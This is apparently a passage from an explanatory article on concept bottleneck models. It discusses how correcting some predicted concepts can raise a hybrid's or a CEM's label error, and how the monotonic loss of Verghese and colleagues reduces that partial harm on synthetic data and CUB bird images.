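where the labelled concept C and the missing factor U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is a number greater than 1. The concept prediction Ĉ is wrong with probability p. The model's one unnamed unit is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they match, so the label predictor can work out U by comparing the unit with the concept value.

1. Before a correction, the label predictor always gets U right. When Ĉ is wrong, the predicted label is off by 1, so the expected squared error is p.
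2. A correction replaces Ĉ with C but leaves the unnamed unit as it was.
3. If Ĉ was wrong, the comparison now gives the wrong value of U. The predicted label is off by b, so the expected squared error is b²p.

With p = 0.01 and b = 100, correcting the concept raises the expected squared error from 0.01 to 100. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits, the entropy of p.

The harm is unlimited here because b can be arbitrarily large. The correction changes the size of the errors, but the share of wrong predictions stays at 1%. In the bird example, the correction reduces accuracy by no more than the share of photographs in which it changes something.

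The theorem also doesn't show that the full-intervention loss is insufficient; the evidence for that comes from experiments that simulate correcting only some concepts. The label predictor in the proof suits predicted concepts and has never received corrected ones. The proof has only one concept, so correcting it is a full correction, and the full-intervention loss would penalise this model heavily.

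### Correcting some concepts but not others

A model with 50 concepts has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrected concepts, more than a thousand trillion. The ordinary task loss trains the label predictor with no concepts corrected, and the full-intervention loss trains it with all of them corrected, so neither covers cases where only some are corrected. If a person changes a bird's breast to yellow but leaves its belly wrongly marked "not yellow", the label predictor may receive a combination that no training bird had.

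Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. For each image and each step it is

max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

If a third correction raises an image's loss from 0.9 to 1.1, the penalty from the monotonic loss is 0.2. If the image's loss instead falls to 0.6, the penalty is zero. If the penalty is always zero, no sequence of true corrections can raise the model's loss. But the penalty would also be zero for a model that ignores its named concepts, so the monotonic loss can prevent corrections from doing harm without making them useful.

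Checking every possible step would take too long, so the researchers sample five steps for each batch of training images. For each step, they randomly choose how many concepts are already correct, which ones, and which comes next. They let this loss adjust only the unnamed units and the label predictor, so the model can't avoid the penalty by making its concept predictions less accurate.

### How much harm the losses prevent

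The first experiments used synthetic data with five labelled concepts and two to 15 unlabelled ones. Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 hybrids with different settings and tested all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without either extra loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful stage. The full-intervention loss eliminated average endpoint harm but not partial harm, and adding the monotonic loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. When the label depended more on the unlabelled concepts, endpoint harm was greater and harmful orders were more common, but the largest partial harm did not increase.

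For a test on photographs, the researchers drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes and trained three hybrids on each set. Each hybrid took the output of a fixed image network as its input and had 32 unnamed units and a linear label predictor. The researchers corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose above its starting value at any intermediate stage. A dash in the table marks a value published only in a chart.

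| | Neither loss | Full-intervention loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint harm | 0.0198 | −0.0019 | – |
| Largest partial harm | – | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful orders | – | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concepts | 0.141 | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The full-intervention loss didn't prevent partial harm, but the monotonic loss reduced it by 93%. Even with both losses, about half of the orders passed through a harmful stage. Concept sets that left more of the species information unexplained again had more of both kinds of harm. Species accuracy hardly changed, but both versions with extra losses predicted the concepts slightly less well than the plain hybrid.

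However, the harm is very small. The researchers counted any increase above 0.00000001 as harmful, so the 91.2% is a poor measure of how much the harm would affect users. A partial harm of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species from 0.500 to 0.497.

The benefits were just as small. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts was equivalent to raising that probability from 0.500 to 0.501, so correcting these hybrids had become safe but had little benefit. The hybrids in Espinosa Zarlenga's tests responded much more strongly. One possible reason is that those tests used CUB's cleaned concept labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, while Verghese and colleagues used the noisier labels of individual photographs. Verghese and colleagues also gave the full-intervention loss a weight of 1, compared with 5 for the earlier hybrids.

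The researchers corrected concepts in random order during both training and testing. A person is more likely to start with the most uncertain or most visible concepts, and the researchers acknowledge that the harm may differ in that case. They also note that some random combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts are implausible, so part of the measured harm may come from situations that would rarely occur in use.

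### What this means for concept embeddings

Verghese and colleagues studied hybrids because their extra information sits in separate units, where it is easier to analyse. Their definition of harm and the cause they identify apply to any model that accepts corrections, including a CEM. When a person corrects one concept in a CEM, the vectors of all the other concepts stay the same, as the unnamed units do in a hybrid. The vector that replaces the corrected concept's mixture also depends on the image, and may be one that the label predictor has rarely received for similar images. The earlier example with an invented active embedding of (0, 2) showed how a true correction could lower the right species' score.

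How often this happens in practice may differ, because most CEMs train with RandInt. With 22 concepts, RandInt corrects five or six on average, so the label predictor learns from partly corrected sets of concepts, which the full-intervention loss never provides. That should give CEMs some protection against harm from partial corrections, but not complete protection, since Lai and colleagues found that harmful sequences of corrections were more common for a CEM than for an IntCEM. Neither 2026 study compared RandInt with the monotonic loss on the same model.

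Applying the monotonic loss to a CEM also raises a practical problem. In a hybrid, the researchers can block this loss from changing the concept predictions while still using it to adjust the unnamed units. In a CEM, the same embeddings determine the concept probability and hold the extra information. Protecting the concept probabilities would therefore mean blocking the loss from changing the embeddings, leaving only the label predictor to adapt. When Verghese and colleagues removed the block from their synthetic hybrids, concept errors increased significantly, but they didn't test whether the same would happen in a CEM.
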